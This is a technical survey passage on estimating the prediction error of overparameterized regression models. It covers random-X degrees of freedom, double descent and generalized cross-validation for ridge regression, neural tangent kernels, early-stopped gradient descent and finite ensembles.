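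For example, when minimum-norm least squares with p = 3n isotropic inputs is trained on responses that are pure noise, the training error is zero. The error at new inputs is σ² from the new noise plus σ²/(3 − 1) from the fitted noise, so x = 1.5. The formula gives ω(1.5) = 1.75 − 1.25 = 0.5. This model, with three parameters per observation, is thus as complex as ordinary least squares with one input for every two observations. The reference model's gap at u = 0.5 is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which matches x.

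An interpolating model cannot be much simpler than this by the same measure. Its training error is zero and its random-X error is at least σ², so x is at least 1, and ω(1) is about 0.38. Even one that predicts as well as possible therefore has about 0.38n random-X degrees of freedom.

Patil and colleagues calculate one version of their measure from a fit to pure noise and another from a fit to the actual data. The second version includes the effect of bias, which can only raise the measure for minimum-norm least squares. The table compares the measures, as multiples of n, for isotropic inputs in large samples. The last column uses r² = 5 and σ² = 1.

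| γ | Fixed-X | Luan and colleagues | Random-X, pure noise | Random-X, with signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 5.5 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.83 |

The figures in Luan and colleagues' work differ from the pure-noise version only in scale. Luan and colleagues convert the gap to degrees of freedom with the fixed-X rule, which multiplies x by n/2, so their measure has no upper limit near the threshold.

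The version with signal does not separate error caused by bias from error caused by fitting noise. At γ = 10, the fitted model predicts values close to zero almost everywhere, which few people would call complex, but it has 0.83n degrees of freedom because its bias is large.

Random-X degrees of freedom also require an estimate of test error. For real data, Patil and colleagues suggest estimating the random-X error by cross-validation, subtracting the training error and applying ω to the result. The calculation also requires a value for σ², and they propose using the estimated error of the best model available. Their measure describes how complex a fitted model is, but it does not replace cross-validation. The pure-noise version needs no test error for the actual responses, but it leaves out the bias.

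Luan and colleagues use their measure to estimate prediction error. They assume the noise variance and the input covariance are known, and they take the excess bias from leave-one-out errors. Near the threshold, this estimate varies so much that it can be negative, so they correct negative values. In their simulations, the corrected estimate varied less than leave-one-out cross-validation, especially near the threshold.

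### The parameter-counting objection

Curth and colleagues argue that double descent in simple models partly reflects how researchers count parameters. They re-examined Belkin and colleagues' experiments on decision trees, boosting and linear regression. In each, they found that the second descent began exactly where the experiment switched to a different way of adding parameters.

The change is easiest to see with trees. A single decision tree cannot have more leaves than training observations, so Belkin and colleagues kept adding parameters by averaging a growing number of fully grown trees. Adding leaves to one tree gives a U-shaped or L-shaped error curve, while averaging more trees gives a curve that only falls. Joining the two curves produces double descent. Curth and colleagues could move the peak, or remove it, by switching earlier from adding leaves to adding trees.

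Curth and colleagues show that linear regression has a similar switch, though it is hidden. Minimum-norm least squares makes the same predictions as a two-step procedure. The first step, without using the responses, replaces the p inputs with n combinations of them, which are the directions in which the training inputs vary. The second step is ordinary least squares on those combinations. Each additional input adds a coefficient to the fit until the threshold is reached. Beyond it, the number of fitted coefficients stays at n, and additional inputs only change the combinations.

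This let them vary the two quantities separately on the digit data. With the number of extra features fixed, the error was U-shaped in the number of fitted combinations, but it fell as they added features while keeping the number of combinations fixed. By switching between the two, they could move the peak or create several. They could also produce a second descent in models that never fit the training data exactly.

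The singular values explain why the peak can move. Keeping fewer than n combinations discards the directions with the smallest singular values, which cause the peak. Curth and colleagues also found that extra features raised the remaining singular values, particularly the small ones. Both observations agree with the theory that the error depends on the small singular values, and that p = n matters because minimum-norm least squares makes them smallest there.

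Curth and colleagues propose replacing p with an effective number of parameters at new inputs, n·E‖h(x₀)‖². When they plotted the test errors from the experiments against this number, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

The exact formulas show how far this goes. For isotropic inputs, the effective number divided by n is simply the variance divided by σ². Call this ratio v. It equals γ/(1 − γ) below the threshold and 1/(γ − 1) above it, so it rises to a peak and falls again. Rewriting the excess error in terms of v gives

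σ²v for γ < 1,

r²/(1 + v) + σ²v for γ > 1.

The expression for γ > 1 is U-shaped in v when r² exceeds σ². With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, its minimum is at v = 1.24, which corresponds to γ = 1.81. But the expressions for γ < 1 and γ > 1 give different curves. At v = 1, the excess error is 1 for the model with γ = 0.5 and 3.5 for the model with γ = 2. The effective number of parameters therefore does not determine the error on its own. Luan and colleagues find a similar result with their own measure, under which the double descent curve becomes two overlapping U-shaped curves.

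The peak is real despite the objection. If an analyst fits 100 inputs by minimum-norm least squares, collecting 90 observations instead of 50 makes predictions worse on average, although the number of parameters is the same. The objection does show that p is a poor measure of complexity beyond the threshold, which is also why a penalty that grows with p fails there.

Curth and colleagues suggest that the effective number could help choose among models with zero training error, since it requires new inputs but no new responses. Their evidence is a single illustration with boosting, which they call anecdotal. For isotropic inputs and a correct linear model, the effective number keeps falling as γ grows, so a rule that picks the smallest effective number would always choose the largest γ. With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, this choice gives an excess error near 5, although 3.47 is possible. In the example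 with 40 observations and 100 inputs in random order, the rule would pick the model with all 100 inputs, which is the best one. The rule does not account for bias, so it works only when the models with the lowest variance do not have much more bias than the others.

Curth and colleagues limit their claims to methods other than deep learning. They leave open whether neural networks also combine several ways of adding parameters, and suggest starting with the known links between random features and two-layer networks.

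## Ridge regression, where generalized cross-validation keeps working

Cp, AIC and BIC cannot rank interpolating models. GCV is zero divided by zero for these models, but the minimum-norm least-squares fit is the limit of ridge regression as the penalty goes to zero, and GCV also has a limit there. In large samples, that limit equals the error at new inputs.

### Ridge regression and its degrees of freedom

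Ridge regression chooses the coefficients β that minimize

(1/n)‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖².

A larger penalty λ shrinks the coefficients more strongly towards zero. The fitted values are Hy, where H = XXᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹, and the degrees of freedom are the sum of the diagonal entries hᵢᵢ of H:

df = Σ sⱼ/(sⱼ + λ), where the sⱼ are the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/n.

Each eigenvalue measures how much the training inputs vary in one direction. A direction with sⱼ far above λ adds almost one degree of freedom, and a direction with sⱼ = λ adds half of one. If p exceeds n and λ falls to zero, df rises to n and the ridge fit becomes the minimum-norm solution.

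A well-chosen penalty removes the peak at p = n. For isotropic inputs, Hastie and colleagues show that the best penalty is λ = σ²γ/r², where r² is again the variance of the signal. Their formula gives these large-sample values for r² = 5 and σ² = 1, with the noise included in the errors:

| γ | Error at new inputs, no penalty | Best λ | df/n | Training error | Error at new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
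| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 10.00 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 2.59 |
| 1.1 | 11.45 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 2.98 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 4.11 |
| 10 | 5.61 | 2.00 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 5.59 |

At the best penalty, the training error is σ²(1 − df/n) and the error at new inputs is σ²/(1 − df/n). These are the large-sample formulas for ordinary least squares with df in place of p. GCV divides the training error by (1 − df/n)², which gives exactly the error at new inputs. At γ = 2, Cp with the same substitution gives 1.76, less than half the correct 4.11.

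### The limit at zero penalty

The ridge residuals are y − Hy = nλ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y, so all of them contain the factor λ. The quantity 1 − df/n is the average diagonal entry of nλ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹ and contains the same factor. GCV squares both, and λ² cancels:

GCV(λ) = [yᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻²y/n] / [tr((XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹)/n]²

If p exceeds n and the n input vectors are linearly independent, XXᵀ has an inverse, and λ can go to zero without difficulty:

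GCV(0) = [yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²y/n] / [tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹)/n]²

For example, take isotropic inputs with γ = 2, r² = 5, σ² = 1 and a penalty of 0.01. The training error is about 0.00043 and (1 − df/n)² is about 0.000096. Both are close to zero, but their ratio is about 4.5, which is also the error of the minimum-norm fit at new inputs.

Hastie and colleagues derive a leave-one-out shortcut for minimum-norm least squares by the same cancellation:

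leave-one-out error = (1/n) Σ ([(XXᵀ)⁻¹y]ᵢ / [(XXᵀ)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ)²

We can check the shortcut on two observations with input vectors (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) and responses 3 and 0. The minimum-norm fit reproduces both responses, so the training error is zero. Here (XXᵀ)⁻¹y = (2, −1), and both diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ are 2/3, so the shortcut gives leave-one-out errors of 3 and −1.5. Refitting confirms them. Without the first observation, all coefficients are zero, so the prediction is 0 and the error is 3 − 0 = 3. Without the second, the coefficients are (1.5, 1.5, 0), so the prediction is 1.5 and the error is 0 − 1.5 = −1.5. The average squared error is 5.625, and GCV(0) gives the same number because the two diagonal entries are equal.

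### Checking the limit against the true error

Suppose the responses are pure noise with variance σ² and the inputs are isotropic. The numerator of GCV(0) is then close to σ² tr((XXᵀ)⁻²)/n. In large samples,

tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹)/n ≈ 1/(p − n) and tr((XXᵀ)⁻²)/n ≈ p/(p − n)³.

Dividing the second by the square of the first gives GCV(0) ≈ σ²p/(p − n) = σ²γ/(γ − 1). This equals the true error, σ² + σ²/(γ − 1).

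A signal adds r²/(p(p − n)) to the numerator. Dividing by the denominator turns this term into r²(1 − 1/γ), which is the squared bias of the minimum-norm fit. With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, GCV therefore gives the correct errors of 11.45 at γ = 1.1 and 4.5 at γ = 2.

### Why dividing works where adding does not

If ridge regression is refit without observation i while nλ is held fixed, its error on that observation is exactly (yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ))/(1 − hᵢᵢ), as in ordinary least squares. Each training residual is therefore the leave-one-out residual multiplied by the known factor 1 − hᵢᵢ. When the penalty is very small, the training residuals and 1 − hᵢᵢ are both close to zero, but dividing one by the other still gives the leave-one-out residuals.

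Cp, by contrast, adds the same amount to the zero training error of every interpolating model. The numerator of GCV(0) still contains the responses, so it reflects both noise and bias without the analyst having to separate them.

As for least squares, GCV's single average factor is accurate only if the hᵢᵢ are nearly equal. Let X₋ᵢ be the training inputs without xᵢ. Then

1/(1 − hᵢᵢ) = 1 + xᵢᵀ(X₋ᵢᵀX₋ᵢ + nλI)⁻¹xᵢ.

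The matrix in the middle does not depend on xᵢ. If xᵢ is a mixture of many independent components, their individual fluctuations average out, and the right-hand side is almost the same for every observation. Patil, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Consistency of Cross-Validation Estimators for High-Dimensional Ridge Regression*, use this to prove that the leave-one-out error tends to the training error times a single factor,

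(1 + tr[(XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹Σ]/n)².

This factor contains the unknown covariance matrix Σ of the inputs. But the hᵢᵢ have mean df/n, so if they are all nearly equal, the factor is close to 1/(1 − df/n)², which the analyst can compute.

For isotropic normal inputs and no penalty, 1/[(XXᵀ)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ has a chi-squared distribution with p − n + 1 degrees of freedom. Its standard deviation is 14 percent of its mean for 100 observations and 200 inputs, and 1.8 percent for 6,000 and 12,000. With 100 observations and 110 inputs it is 43 percent, so the argument for a single factor is weak close to the threshold.

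### The consistency theorems

Hastie and colleagues proved that GCV and leave-one-out cross-validation converge to the random-X error of ridge regression as the number of parameters and the sample size grow in proportion. Their theorem assumes a correct linear model, isotropic inputs and random coefficients with no preferred direction. The convergence is uniform over any range of penalties bounded away from zero, so ridge regression tuned by either method predicts as well in the limit as it would with the best penalty in that range.

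Patil and colleagues removed most of these restrictions. The linear model must still be correct, with noise independent of the inputs, but the coefficients can be any fixed vector of bounded norm. The inputs can be correlated, as long as they are linear mixtures of independent components and the eigenvalues of Σ stay between two positive constants. Both the noise and the components need finite moments of order slightly above four. The result concerns the error of the model fitted to the observed data, not an average over training samples.

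When γ differs from 1, the range of penalties now includes zero and some negative values. It starts just above −(√γ − 1)² times the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, or −0.17 for isotropic inputs with γ = 2. A negative penalty can be useful because the minimum-norm fit already shrinks the coefficients, sometimes too much. Patil and colleagues simulated 6,000 observations with 12,000 correlated inputs. The best penalty was negative when the coefficients pointed in the direction in which the inputs varied most, and positive when they pointed in the direction of least variation. GCV and leave-one-out followed the true error closely in both cases. Patil and colleagues caution that convergence may be slow in some problems, possibly when the best penalty is near zero.

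They also proved, without assuming a linear model, that GCV and leave-one-out converge to each other. The responses need only have mean zero and finite variance, and the conditions on the inputs stay the same.

*Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (Shinkyu, 2026) shows that GCV is also consistent when the linear model is misspecified. The true function can be nonlinear, but the mean squared difference between it and its best linear approximation must go to zero as n grows. The other assumptions are much the same, and the penalty can again be zero or negative.

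This extension is narrower than it may appear, because *Estimating Functionals of the Out-of-Sample Error Distribution in High-Dimensional Ridge Regression* (Patil, Rinaldo and Tibshirani, 2022) had already covered nonlinear functions without requiring the misspecification to vanish. Its proof requires the response to have more than four bounded moments, whereas Shinkyu's requires only two. The difference matters for functions with rare, very large values. In Shinkyu's example, the true function exceeds a linear one by p with probability 1/p³. The mean square of this excess is 1/p, which vanishes as p grows, but its mean fourth power is p, which is unbounded. The 2022 paper also extends GCV and leave-one-out to estimate the whole distribution of errors on new data, not just the mean squared error.

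Shinkyu simulated 100 observations with 10 to 4,000 inputs. Ridge regression predicted about as well with the penalty chosen by GCV as with the best penalty, and considerably better than the lasso, whether or not the linear model was correct. All the inputs had equal coefficients, which favours ridge regression over the lasso, because the lasso sets many coefficients to zero.

*The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators* (Han and Xu, 2023) shows that, for most coefficient vectors, nearly the same ridge penalty minimizes the error at new inputs, at the training inputs and in the coefficients themselves. Tuning by GCV therefore comes close to minimizing all three errors. It also gives the shortest valid confidence intervals among those built from debiased ridge estimates. The shared penalty suggests that a fixed-X correction with a known noise variance could also find a good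 penalty for a given set of inputs, even though it would badly underestimate the error at new ones.

### Kernels taken from neural networks

The formulas for GCV and leave-one-out depend on the inputs only through XXᵀ, the matrix of inner products between observations. Kernel ridge regression replaces these inner products with another measure of similarity, called a kernel. This amounts to ridge regression on transformed features, of which there may be infinitely many. Hastie and colleagues note that the zero-penalty shortcut for leave-one-out also holds for kernels.

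A neural network's gradients define such a kernel, called its neural tangent kernel. Each image has one feature per network parameter, the derivative of the network's output with respect to that parameter. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) used these kernels to test GCV on real data. They took the kernels from residual networks, a standard design for image recognition, with 18 to 101 layers. One network had random parameters, and the others had been trained on the large image collection ImageNet. On five image data sets, they fitted kernel ridge regressions with many sample sizes and penalties, then compared GCV with the actual error on new images.

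More than 90 percent of the GCV estimates were within 0.09 of the actual error, in both absolute and relative terms. They were accurate even where the training error was far below the test error. The table shows how strongly GCV and two rival measures correlated with the test error:

| Images and network | GCV | Eigenvalues only | Coefficient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 18 layers, random parameters | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
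| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| CIFAR-100, 34 layers | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| Flowers-102, 50 layers | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| Food-101, 101 layers | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

The first alternative to GCV uses the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix and two constants for the strength of the signal and the noise. Wei and colleagues fitted these constants to the observed test errors, but GCV still did better on every data set. The second alternative, the length of the coefficient vector divided by √n, is typical of theoretical bounds on the generalization gap. Its relationship to the test error had the wrong sign throughout, because the coefficients grew with the sample size while the test error fell.

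GCV was least accurate at small penalties, where its estimates drifted slightly from the true error. Wei and colleagues' theory is also weakest there, because their bound on GCV's error is roughly 1/(λ√n), which gives no guarantee at λ = 0. The bound also assumes that the kernel matrix behaves like certain large random matrices, which they could check only indirectly. However, it does not require p/n to stay fixed or the coefficient vector to have bounded length. It also doesn't need to treat noise separately, because noise in the responses has the same effect as one more input with a tiny variance and a huge coefficient.

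In these results, GCV estimates the error of regression on a network's gradients and does not directly estimate the error of the trained network. The regression misclassified 6.7 percent of new CIFAR-10 images, compared with 4.3 percent when Wei and colleagues trained the whole network further on the same data. On Food-101, the figures were 21.3 and 15.3 percent.

Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, later filled part of the theoretical gap at small penalties by proving that GCV is close to the test error of kernel ridge regression uniformly over a range of penalties that includes zero. Their bounds apply at finite sample sizes and allow infinitely many features. The bounds require conditions on the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions, which they verified for standard examples such as kernels on a high-dimensional sphere, but not for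 kernels from trained networks.

In *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE*, Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025) used GCV as a training objective rather than just a measure of error. KARE, the kernel alignment risk estimator, is GCV written for kernels. They adjusted a network's parameters to minimize the GCV of its tangent kernel, rather than the network's training error, and then predicted with that kernel. In simulations with 1,000 observations and ten inputs, this gave a lower test error than either the conventionally trained network or that network's tangent kernel. It also gave a lower test error on handwritten digits and particle physics data, when each kernel method used its best penalty.

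However, the minimized criterion may not reliably estimate the resulting error. The consistency theorems for ridge regression cover a search over one penalty, whereas Schwab and colleagues searched over all the parameters of a network. The lowest value in such a large search may be well below the true error, as with the search over subsets of inputs. Their evidence for the method comes from separate test data, so it does not depend on the criterion's final value.

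### Where the guarantee lapses

The theorems cover a single ridge fit to independent observations. GCV can fail for gradient descent stopped early and for averages of a finite number of ridge fits. *Corrected generalized cross-validation for finite ensembles of penalized estimators* (2023) addresses the second case. GCV can also fail when heavy-tailed inputs give a few observations very high leverage. Leave-one-out avoids this problem by using each observation's leverage hᵢᵢ separately.

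Correlated observations are a problem for both methods. In an extreme case, a data set of 200 rows contains each of 100 distinct observations twice. Least squares with 50 normal inputs and σ² = 1 then has an expected training error of 0.5 and an expected error of 2.02 at new inputs. With 200 as the sample size, the GCV estimate is 0.5/(1 − 50/200)² = 0.89, which is below the noise variance. Leave-one-out also underestimates the error, because a copy of each omitted row stays in the training data.

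*Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) analyses the more realistic case of time series, in which neighbouring observations resemble each other. For normal data, its formulas imply that ordinary GCV is too low. An earlier correction by Altman, which allows for correlated noise but not correlated inputs, is generally too high. The paper's replacement, CorrGCV, is exact in proportional asymptotics if the noise has the same correlations over time as the inputs. With the duplicated rows, CorrGCV multiplies the training error by 4 instead of GCV's 1.78 and gives 2, the correct large-sample value. The analyst has to know or estimate the correlations between observations, which is easier if the correlations depend only on the time between observations.

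The training error is no longer proportional to the error at new inputs if the noise and the inputs have different correlations, or if the new inputs have a different covariance matrix from the training inputs. Atanasov and colleagues conclude that no correction of the GCV type exists in these cases, because the right multiplier depends on unknowns such as the noise level. *ROTI-GCV* (2024) modifies GCV for a different class of data, in which rotating the input coordinates leaves the distribution unchanged. This class allows dependent observations but not correlated inputs.

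With correlated data, the right estimate also depends on which new observations the model has to predict. Error is lower for the next few time steps than for the distant future because those steps are more similar to the training data. The basic form of CorrGCV estimates error for the distant future, and Atanasov and colleagues give a further factor for near-term forecasts.

Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, state that ordinary cross-validation remains unbiased only if a new observation is related to the training data in the same way as an omitted observation is related to the rest. Suppose a data set contains many patients from each of several hospitals. Omitting patients at random is appropriate if the model will be used for new patients at the same hospitals, but it underestimates the error if the model will be used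 at other hospitals. For such cases, Yuval and Rosset add an estimate of the bias to the cross-validation error. Their correction applies to any prediction method, including deep networks, but the analyst needs a model of how the observations are correlated.

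## Early stopping and model averaging, where generalized cross-validation fails

Stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty, and so does averaging models fitted to different subsamples. However, generalized cross-validation (GCV) does not converge to the error at new inputs for early stopping, and it does so for averaging only when the number of models goes to infinity.

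### Gradient descent and its degrees of freedom

Gradient descent for least squares starts with all coefficients at zero and repeats the step

β̂ₖ = β̂ₖ₋₁ + (δ/n) Xᵀ(y − Xβ̂ₖ₋₁),

where δ is the step size. The new coefficients are a linear function of the responses and the old coefficients, so after any number of steps they are still linear in the responses. The fitted values are therefore Hₖy, where the matrix Hₖ depends only on the inputs, the step size and the number of steps. The sum of its diagonal entries gives the degrees of freedom, and GCV has the same formula as for ridge regression.

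If the steps are small, only the total training time T = kδ matters. In a direction where XXᵀ/n has eigenvalue s, each step multiplies the residual by 1 − δs, so k steps multiply it by about e^(−Ts). Ridge regression with penalty λ multiplies it by λ/(s + λ). Both methods leave more of the residual in directions where the inputs vary little, and this similarity makes GCV look like a natural choice for early stopping.

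*Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* (Patil, Wu and Tibshirani, 2024) proves that GCV is inconsistent at almost every stopping time T. This holds even with a correct linear model, independent standard normal inputs and normal noise, when p/n tends to any positive constant. The proof derives the large-sample limits of GCV and of the true error. Both limits are analytic functions of T, and their expansions around T = 0 differ, so they can agree only at isolated times.

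Evaluating the two limits for a signal variance of r² = 5 and a noise variance of σ² = 1 gives these values:

| Training time T | True error, γ = 0.5 | GCV, γ = 0.5 | True error, γ = 2 | GCV, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.33 | 4.15 | 4.55 |
| 2 | 1.97 | 1.89 | 4.16 | 5.88 |
| 10 | 1.85 | 1.90 | 4.45 | 18.8 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 1.98 | 4.50 | 38.6 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.50 | infinite |

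With half as many inputs as observations, GCV at first slightly underestimates the true error and later slightly overestimates it, and the discrepancy disappears as gradient descent converges to ordinary least squares. With twice as many inputs as observations, GCV grows without limit while the true error barely changes.

Using GCV to choose the stopping time would also lead an analyst to stop too early at γ = 2. At T = 0.5, GCV is 4.22, lower than at any time in the table, but the true error is 4.33, higher than at T = 1 or T = 2. The mistake increases the error only slightly in this example.

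An aside in the paper mistakenly gives the limit of the true error above the threshold as r² + σ², the error of always predicting zero, which would be 6 here. Gradient descent converges to the minimum-norm solution, and both the paper's own formula for the true error and the minimum-norm formula give 4.5.

### Why GCV diverges above the threshold

When p exceeds n, all n eigenvalues of XXᵀ/n are positive, so training eventually removes the residual in every direction. If the responses are pure noise, GCV is σ² times the mean of the squared residual factors divided by the square of their mean. This ratio depends on how unequal the factors become.

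For two directions with eigenvalues 0.2 and 2, ridge regression with a very small penalty λ gives factors close to λ/0.2 and λ/2, so the first is about ten times the second however small λ is. Under gradient descent, the first factor is e^(1.8T) times the second, or about 6 times at T = 1, 8,100 times at T = 5 and 66 million times at T = 10.

Late in training, almost all the remaining residual therefore lies in the few directions with the smallest eigenvalues. If a fraction f of the directions have equal factors and the rest have factors near zero, the average squared factor is 1/f times the square of the average. In the large-sample limit, f goes to zero as training continues, so GCV goes to infinity. In a finite sample, f cannot fall below 1/n, and GCV levels off at order nσ².

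### Why the leave-one-out shortcut fails

Unequal residual factors explain the divergence late in training, but GCV is also wrong early in training and below the threshold. Dividing a training residual by 1 − hᵢᵢ gives the exact leave-one-out error for ridge regression but the wrong error for gradient descent, even after a single step.

After one gradient descent step from zero, the prediction for observation i is hyᵢ + o, where h = (δ/n)‖xᵢ‖² and o is the contribution of the other observations. Omitting observation i while keeping δ/n fixed changes the prediction to o, so the leave-one-out error is yᵢ − o. The usual shortcut divides the training residual by 1 − h, which instead gives yᵢ − o/(1 − h). For example, if yᵢ = 2, h = 0.5 and o = 0.5, the training residual is 0.5 and the leave-one-out error is 1.5, but the shortcut gives 1.

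Patil and colleagues explain the general case by imagining that the analyst restores the omitted observation but replaces its response with its leave-one-out prediction. In ridge regression, the restored observation has a residual of zero at the leave-one-out solution, so adding it does not change the fit, which is why the shortcut works. In gradient descent, the artificial response matches only the final prediction. At earlier steps the coefficients predict something else, so the restored observation has a nonzero residual and pulls the coefficients away from the leave-one-out path.

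The remedy for ridge regression with heavy-tailed inputs, using each diagonal entry of Hₖ separately, would not solve this problem. With independent normal inputs, these entries are nearly equal in large samples, so using them separately would make almost no difference.

### Exact leave-one-out along the path

Leave-one-out cross-validation, which refits the model without each observation in turn, still works. Patil and colleagues prove that the exact leave-one-out error converges to the true error uniformly over all steps of gradient descent as p and n grow in proportion. Stopping at the step with the lowest leave-one-out error is therefore as good, in the limit, as stopping at the best step.

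The theorem allows correlated inputs and a nonlinear true function, as long as the function does not change too abruptly. The inputs must be linear mixtures of independent components, and neither these components nor the noise can have heavy tails. The total training time must stay bounded as n grows, and the number of steps must grow more slowly than n/(log n)^(3/2), so the theorem covers early stopping but not training to convergence.

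In their main experiment, Patil and colleagues used 3,000 observations, independent standard normal inputs, a noise variance of 1 and a step size of 0.01. With 6,000 inputs, GCV moved far from the true error as training went on, while leave-one-out stayed accurate throughout. They also tried 1,500 inputs, where the theory predicts a much smaller discrepancy. The figure's caption gives the signal vector a length of 5, but the appendix gives a squared length of 5. With 6,000 inputs, the true error would level off near 14.5 if the length is 5 and near 4.5 if the squared length is 5, and GCV would diverge in both cases.

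When p is about as large as n, refitting with k steps of gradient descent for each of n omitted observations takes on the order of n³k operations. Patil and colleagues avoid the refits by updating the artificial response at every step to equal the current leave-one-out prediction, so the restored observation has no effect on the coefficients. The resulting exact recursion takes on the order of n³ + n²k + nk² operations. With 3,000 observations and 3,000 steps, that is roughly a thousand times fewer, ignoring constants. But the recursion needs a spectral decomposition of the inputs, which takes more computation than solving the original least-squares problem directly. Patil and colleagues present the recursion as evidence that exact shortcuts are possible and expect others to find more practical ones.

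The individual leave-one-out errors also estimate the whole distribution of errors on new data, so they can be used to build prediction intervals. For a 90 percent interval, the analyst adds the 5th and 95th percentiles of these errors to the prediction for a new input. Patil and colleagues prove that the coverage approaches the nominal level for the training sample at hand, a stronger guarantee than one that holds only on average over training samples.

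They tested the intervals on 2,500 observations with 5,000 correlated inputs, a nonlinear true function and noise from a t distribution with five degrees of freedom. Coverage was close to nominal along the entire path. The theorem excludes noise with such heavy tails, so the method may work in more cases than the theorem covers. The intervals were typically shortest late in training, because the signal lay along the direction in which the inputs varied most. Routinely stopping early would have produced wider intervals than necessary.

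### Corrections that use earlier steps

In the one-step example, the leave-one-out error yᵢ − o equals the training residual plus hyᵢ, where yᵢ is the residual before the step. This suggests that adding a multiple of an earlier residual to the current one is a better correction than division.

More recent estimators for iterative algorithms are built in a similar way. Tan and Bellec (2026) write in *Generalization Error Estimation for Primal-Dual Algorithms in Non-Smooth Regression* that their earlier estimators for gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent adjust each fitted value by a weighted combination of results from previous steps. The estimator for stochastic gradient descent also covers robust regression with heavy-tailed noise.

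The 2026 paper extends this approach to losses that are not smooth, such as least absolute deviations, which minimizes the sum of absolute errors and so reduces the influence of outliers. Ordinary gradient descent does not apply directly to such losses, and neither do leave-one-out approximations that expand a smooth loss. Analysts instead use primal-dual algorithms, which update the coefficients together with a second set of variables, one for each observation. Tan and Bellec correct the fitted values with a weighted combination of the past values of this second set.

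One version of their estimator requires the covariance matrix of the inputs, and the other computes its weights from the data alone. They prove that both are accurate for normally distributed inputs and a correct linear model, as long as the number of steps stays fixed while n grows. They extend the result to some non-normal inputs for one method, which combines a ridge penalty with the square root of the usual squared-error loss. In their simulations, the estimates stayed close to the true error along the path.

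### Why averaging a few models misleads GCV

Suppose an analyst draws M random subsamples of k observations each, fits the same penalized least-squares method to each subsample, and averages the coefficients. The degrees of freedom of the averaged model, df, are the average of those of the individual fits. GCV divides the averaged model's squared error on all n observations by (1 − d)², where d = df/n.

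*Corrected generalized cross-validation for finite ensembles of penalized estimators* proves that this estimate is too high for finite M. The reason is that each model has seen some of the n observations and not others. On an observation outside its subsample, a model's residual is a genuine prediction error. On an observation inside it, the residual is approximately the leave-one-out error multiplied by 1 − df/k. With c = k/n, this factor equals 1 − d/c. Across all observations, the factor therefore averages

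c(1 − d/c) + (1 − c) = 1 − d,

which is exactly the factor that GCV assumes.

The squared error of the average model, however, contains M² products of residuals, one for each ordered pair of models. For two different models, the subsamples are independent, so the product of their factors averages (1 − d)², as GCV requires. When a model is paired with itself, the squared factor averages (1 − d)² plus the factor's variance. The factor is 1 − d/c with probability c and 1 otherwise, so its variance is d²(1 − c)/c, or d²(n/k − 1).

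Only M of the M² products pair a model with itself. If R is the true error of the average model and R̄ is the mean error of the individual models, then

training error of the average ≈ (1 − d)²R + d²(n/k − 1)R̄/M.

Dividing by (1 − d)² and rearranging gives the corrected criterion:

corrected GCV = GCV − (1/M) · [d²/(1 − d)²] · (n/k − 1) · R̄

The correction vanishes as M goes to infinity, so GCV is consistent for infinite ensembles as long as d stays below one. It also vanishes when k = n, because all the models are then identical. The paper derives the same formula more rigorously using Stein's formula, a form of integration by parts for normal variables.

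The correction can be large when the individual models are close to the interpolation threshold. Take 200 observations, 90 independent normal inputs and σ² = 1, and fit ordinary least squares to random subsamples of 100. In the large-sample approximation, each model has an error of 10 and the average of M models has an error of 1.82 + 8.18/M. GCV then gives these values:

| Number of models | True error | GCV | Correction |
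|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.91 | 9.26 | 3.35 |
| 10 | 2.64 | 3.31 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.97 | 0.07 |

With two models, GCV is 57 percent too high. With 100, the difference is under 4 percent, and the average model predicts almost as well as least squares on all 200 observations, whose error is 1.82.

### Estimating the correction

The analyst still needs to estimate R̄. One option is to apply ordinary GCV to each model on its own subsample, dividing the model's training error by (1 − df/k)². This becomes unstable when the models nearly interpolate their subsamples, since the divisor approaches zero. The other option is to divide each model's average squared residual over all n observations by 1 − 2d + d²n/k. For an interpolating model this divisor is 1 − k/n, so the estimate is the average squared error on the observations outside the subsample. In the simulations, an estimator of the second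 kind was more accurate, especially for small subsamples and small penalties.

Estimating the error separately for every pair of models would also be consistent, but the computation grows with M², compared with M for corrected GCV. Corrected GCV also requires no refitting and holds back no observations. Out-of-bag estimates rely on observations not used to fit the models, so they become unreliable when large subsamples leave few such observations.

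### Rates, assumptions and simulations

*Corrected generalized cross-validation for finite ensembles of penalized estimators* proves that the relative error of the corrected criterion is of order 1/√n, provided that M, p/n and n/k stay bounded. The proof assumes normal inputs, a correct linear model with normal noise and a strongly convex penalty, such as ridge or the elastic net (which combines ridge and lasso). The bound grows as M⁴, but this seems to be an artefact of the proof, since the simulations show no such growth in the error.

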